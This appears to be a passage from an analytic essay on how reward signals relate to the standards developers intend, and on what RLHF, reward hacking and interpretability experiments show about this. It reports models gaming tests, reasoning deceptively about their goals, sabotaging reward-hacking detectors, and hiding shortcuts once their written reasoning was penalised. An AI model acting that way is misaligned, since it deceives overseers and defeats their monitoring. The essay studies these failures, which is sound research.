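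Text satisfies the first condition indirectly, because the people who write it deal with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told them. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to training on preferences. When raters prefer factually accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help produce them. Those states acquire the function of tracking facts, so a model that states a falsehood has malfunctioned, as a heart does when it stops pumping.

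The argument is explicitly limited to cases where accuracy is one of the criteria for the preferences that training rewards, and to domains where the training has emphasised it. It does not require the model to be accurate all the time. An animal may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but its alarm state still represents predators.

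Williams reaches a similar conclusion and gives an example. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people had heard. Answering "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model trained only to predict text, since that would be the most likely next word, but a failure for a model trained to give correct answers. According to Williams, RLHF can train a model to give correct answers, since it selects against false or incoherent answers *because* they are false or incoherent.

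The Kraków example distinguishes truth from the statistics of text, but not from what raters believe. Raters who hadn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw" too.

Reynolds concentrates on this second difference. What raters approve of is a fact about particular people in a particular setting, and a policy can track it very well. A sycophantic model therefore "accurately tracks the wrong target". Rewards from a test suite or proof checker instead target a criterion that someone specified independently of anyone's approval of the output. This holds only if the checker is adequate, since tests may be incomplete and the checker may make the same mistakes as the model. Reynolds concludes that a checker's reward provides more than mere approval, and that approval should not be treated as if it were aimed at truth.

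Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that if a company tells raters to prefer accurate answers, and the raters try to, then accuracy affects training through their approval. Similarly, a student who learns chemistry from a teacher's marks has learned about chemistry, not only about the teacher.

Reynolds could reply that the instruction is not enough. Ratings can correct a model about a fact only if the raters' judgment depends on that fact, for example because they checked records or ran the code. The evaluators studied by Wen, Zhong and colleagues earned more for correct verdicts but still accepted many wrong answers. A student whose teacher marks by confidence and neat handwriting may learn some chemistry, but not because of the marks. Reynolds makes a related point about a model trained on a large body of propaganda. Its outputs would show the lasting effects of many corrections, but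 the propagandists made those corrections to please an audience or a party, not to match the facts.

Reynolds grants that a model's states can be about the world, but argues that this leaves open whether anything can detect and repair a new error. Even a good checker does this only while it is running. For example, a model that learned arithmetic using a checker's feedback still can't determine whether today's sales figure is right.

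The two accounts are therefore closer than they first appear. Both allow that feedback can select for states that track the facts when raters can check those facts. If raters can't, Coelho Mollo and Millière can still say that accuracy was the criterion, but it is hard to see how accuracy could have affected the training.

Other critics doubt that post-training matters so much for meaning. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should make the difference between meaningful and meaningless states, when models such as GPT-3 wrote impressive text without it. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Cojocariu objects that the model only borrows its connection to the world from the raters. Reynolds replies to Grindrod that feedback can be marginal to whether outputs mean anything and still be important to what corrects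 them. In a later Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

### Identical models with different histories

Even with a complete theory of what a model's states represent, a developer might not be able to predict what the model will do. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, for a different purpose, an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They hold that the untrained network's states would not represent anything, because nothing selected them. But the two networks would give the same outputs, with the same probabilities, to every prompt.

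So if history determines what a state is *supposed* to track, we can't predict from that history alone how the network will behave in a new situation. The two reporters illustrate the reverse case, since two training runs could use the same labels for the same purpose and still produce different reporters because their random starting points differed. On this theory, both reporters might have the function of telling the truth about the diamond, and one would fail to perform it whenever the video misled people.

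Coelho Mollo and Millière largely set aside the problem of which link in a causal chain a state represents. They think traditional worries about this are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable when a theory has to explain how a frog catches flies, but it doesn't help someone who must choose between two reporters, since the choice affects what the system will report on the day of the theft.

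Their blog post also raises a possibility that matches neither reporter. A model's training differs so much from an animal's life that its states may track "alien" features, which matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to human concepts. The model might learn a third thing that happened to correlate with both $S$ and $R$, instead of learning either one.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

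In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that no sensory signal can serve as ground truth about whether an output is good. A reward reaches the training process through a camera, a keyboard or a person, and any reading could occur in circumstances where everything the developer cares about goes wrong. For example, a webcam can show happy people because people are happy or because someone has put a screen in front of it. This ambiguity is a fact about the world, so it remains whatever learning algorithm the developer uses.

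He adds that nobody knows how to use rewards to reliably direct a system at things in the world, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its inputs and rewards. He allows that this might happen by accident, since humans care about many things beyond their own sensations.

The first claim is hard to dispute for a single fixed signal, though a proof checker is nearly an exception because it only has to examine the proof itself. The second depends on how a reward affects what a model learns. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave a different account of that effect in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour and does not automatically become something the trained system pursues.

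Suppose a developer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at the time, which concern cans, bins and arm movements. The robot may later learn that the button causes updates, but if it has never pressed the button itself, no reward has strengthened a plan to do so. It can predict the reward without pursuing it, just as a person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasant without wanting to take it.

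If Turner is right, a flaw in the reward matters only when training encounters it. The button might also respond to a thrown ball, but if nobody throws one during training, this fault doesn't affect the parameters. A comment on LessWrong's *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* applies the idea to the two reporters. It argues that training could produce an honest reporter even if the reward didn't judge honesty perfectly in every possible situation, because the rewards the reporter actually receives could strengthen the circuits of a direct translator.

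The gradient argument at the start of this section supports Turner in that, if $R$ and $S$ agree throughout training, the reward's faults elsewhere can't influence the result. But $S$ has no advantage either, and Turner's account doesn't show that the direct translator is the likelier outcome. Like Turner, Yudkowsky denies that a system must end up pursuing what its training rewarded. He points out that natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people invented contraception. He infers that developers have little control over the goals that training produces, while Turner thinks developers can shape those goals by choosing which behaviour to reinforce and in which situations.

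Turner's account is also less reassuring once a policy discovers a flaw in the reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions and training strengthens those that are rewarded, including any that exploit the flaw. A language model may also have read about such exploits before reinforcement learning begins.

### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates the reward from the goal in another way. He is mainly concerned with people and animals. On his view, a biological reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to estimate and increase, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. He calls the quantity "basic value". It is defined by its role in motivation, so the view doesn't assume that anything in the world is objectively valuable.

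He shows that an ordinary learning rule can work with such evidence. In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much value it can expect from a situation $s$, and corrects the estimate when it moves to the next situation $s'$. If $o$ is the signal it receives on the way, the correction depends on the error

$$\delta = [\,o + V(s')\,] - V(s)$$

A mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese finds more value than it expected, so it raises its estimate for the sound. In simple cases, the estimates converge on the hidden quantity if the signal is right on average for each step:

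$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u(s, a, s')$$

where $u$ is the basic value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and arriving in $s'$. Random errors then do no lasting harm. If the signal is systematically misleading, the estimates converge on the wrong thing. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the hidden quantity is healthy eating and the signal is sugar.

An agent of this kind would have a reason not to tamper with its own reward, because pressing a button that produces the signal would only create misleading evidence, like arranging an optical illusion for oneself. It could also correct its estimates by reasoning, just as someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

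Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a language model learns to treat its reward as evidence of $S$, though it would be very useful if it did. The reward changes the model's parameters but isn't one of its inputs, and nothing requires the model to represent a hidden quantity behind the reward. Even a model that did so would need other evidence to discover that it had learned something false about sugar from the signal.

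### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation tested what a policy learns when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

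The reward $R$ and the standard $S$ both depended on getting the coin, so they agreed in training and would also have agreed in the new levels, where running past the coin earned nothing. The agent learned neither $R$ nor $S$ but a third rule, roughly "go right", which matched both in every training level. Inductive bias probably favoured this rule because moving right was useful at almost every step, while the coin mattered only at the end.

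Researchers at DeepMind found something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and collected penalties as it went.

Both results support Turner's claim that a reward need not become a policy's goal. They also show that a perfect reward isn't enough. But the networks were small and had learned only the game, whereas a current language model starts with detailed information about coins, games and what players are supposed to do. Its inductive bias could be much better or much worse, and we can't determine which from experiments done in 2022.

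### Permission to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, examined a language model trained with a faulty reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the task, such as ending the program early with a code that the testing software treats as success. They then trained the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such tricks.

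The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in ways that no reward had encouraged. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively about half the time. When asked to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

They then repeated the training with an instruction in the prompt that made cheating acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

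Both runs rewarded the same tricks, so if the model had simply learned to seek $R$, the wording of the prompt should have made little difference to how it behaved elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it mattered because of what the model had already learned from human writing. People who cheat against instructions often do other bad things, so strengthening that kind of cheating also strengthened the traits that go with it, whereas cheating with permission is more like following instructions.

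The result fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. But it is not reassuring about flawed rewards, because the model learned something broader and worse than the flaw. Developers had arranged for the model to discover the tricks by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks, so the study shows what learning to cheat can lead to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

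MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave the misbehaving model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled those chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. A policy that behaved well everywhere would have earned the same reward on the chat prompts as one that behaved well only in conversation, and the training produced something closer to the latter.

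### A penalty on written reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the written reasoning would have overestimated how well the penalty worked. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had reported the same pattern in a deliberate experiment. When a model was penalised for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

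$R$ and $S$ differed here from the start, because the standard was that the model should not take shortcuts, while the penalty depended on whether it wrote about them. Suppose, with invented figures, that completing a task earns 1 point, mentioning a shortcut loses 0.5 points, a shortcut always completes the task, and an honest attempt completes it 40% of the time. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.5 points, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 1. Since unmentioned shortcuts earn the most, we would expect the gradient to produce the observed increase in them without any special inductive bias.

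Inductive bias may still have affected how quickly the model stopped mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Leaving out a sentence about a shortcut is a much smaller change than learning to solve the problem properly. The model did not need to plan to deceive anyone, because training made those sentences less likely and the behaviour they described could continue without them.

The run is also relevant to the two reporters, because developers often treat written reasoning as a report of what a model is doing. Once they reward or penalise the report by how it looks to a reader, training favours reports that look right, which a human simulator is very good at producing. Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

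### Changing the model's internal states

If a model's reports are unreliable, researchers can examine the computations that produce its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a small model trained only to predict legal moves in records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that matched the board position. When researchers altered those states so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as the player's own, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the states affected the output.

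Williams explains how researchers could use the same method to test which of two things a model's internal states track. The states for countries and their capitals may correspond to the facts, or to which names people most often write together. These differ for some countries. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could shift the states towards the true pairs or towards the common ones, and see which change improved the model's answers more.

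Existing experiments only partly answer whether a trained model learns the standard or the signal. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the same change to a model's internal state turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. When Chen, Gan and colleagues moved a model's internal coordinates for a city away from its real location, the model became worse at naming the country. But Williams points out that they did not compare this with a change to the statistics of words. Their models had also been trained only to predict text, so success should have meant giving the most likely answer rather than the true one.

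For RLHF, the comparison would need to include what raters believe. Researchers could choose questions on which raters share a known mistake, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, and see whether the model's answers depend on internal states that match the facts or on ones that match the mistake. This works only where someone already knows that the raters are wrong, so nobody could have used the 3SUM hypothesis this way in the summer of 2026. A model that passed the test on colds might still repeat its raters' beliefs about running times, because the test questions, like the training examples, are finite in number.
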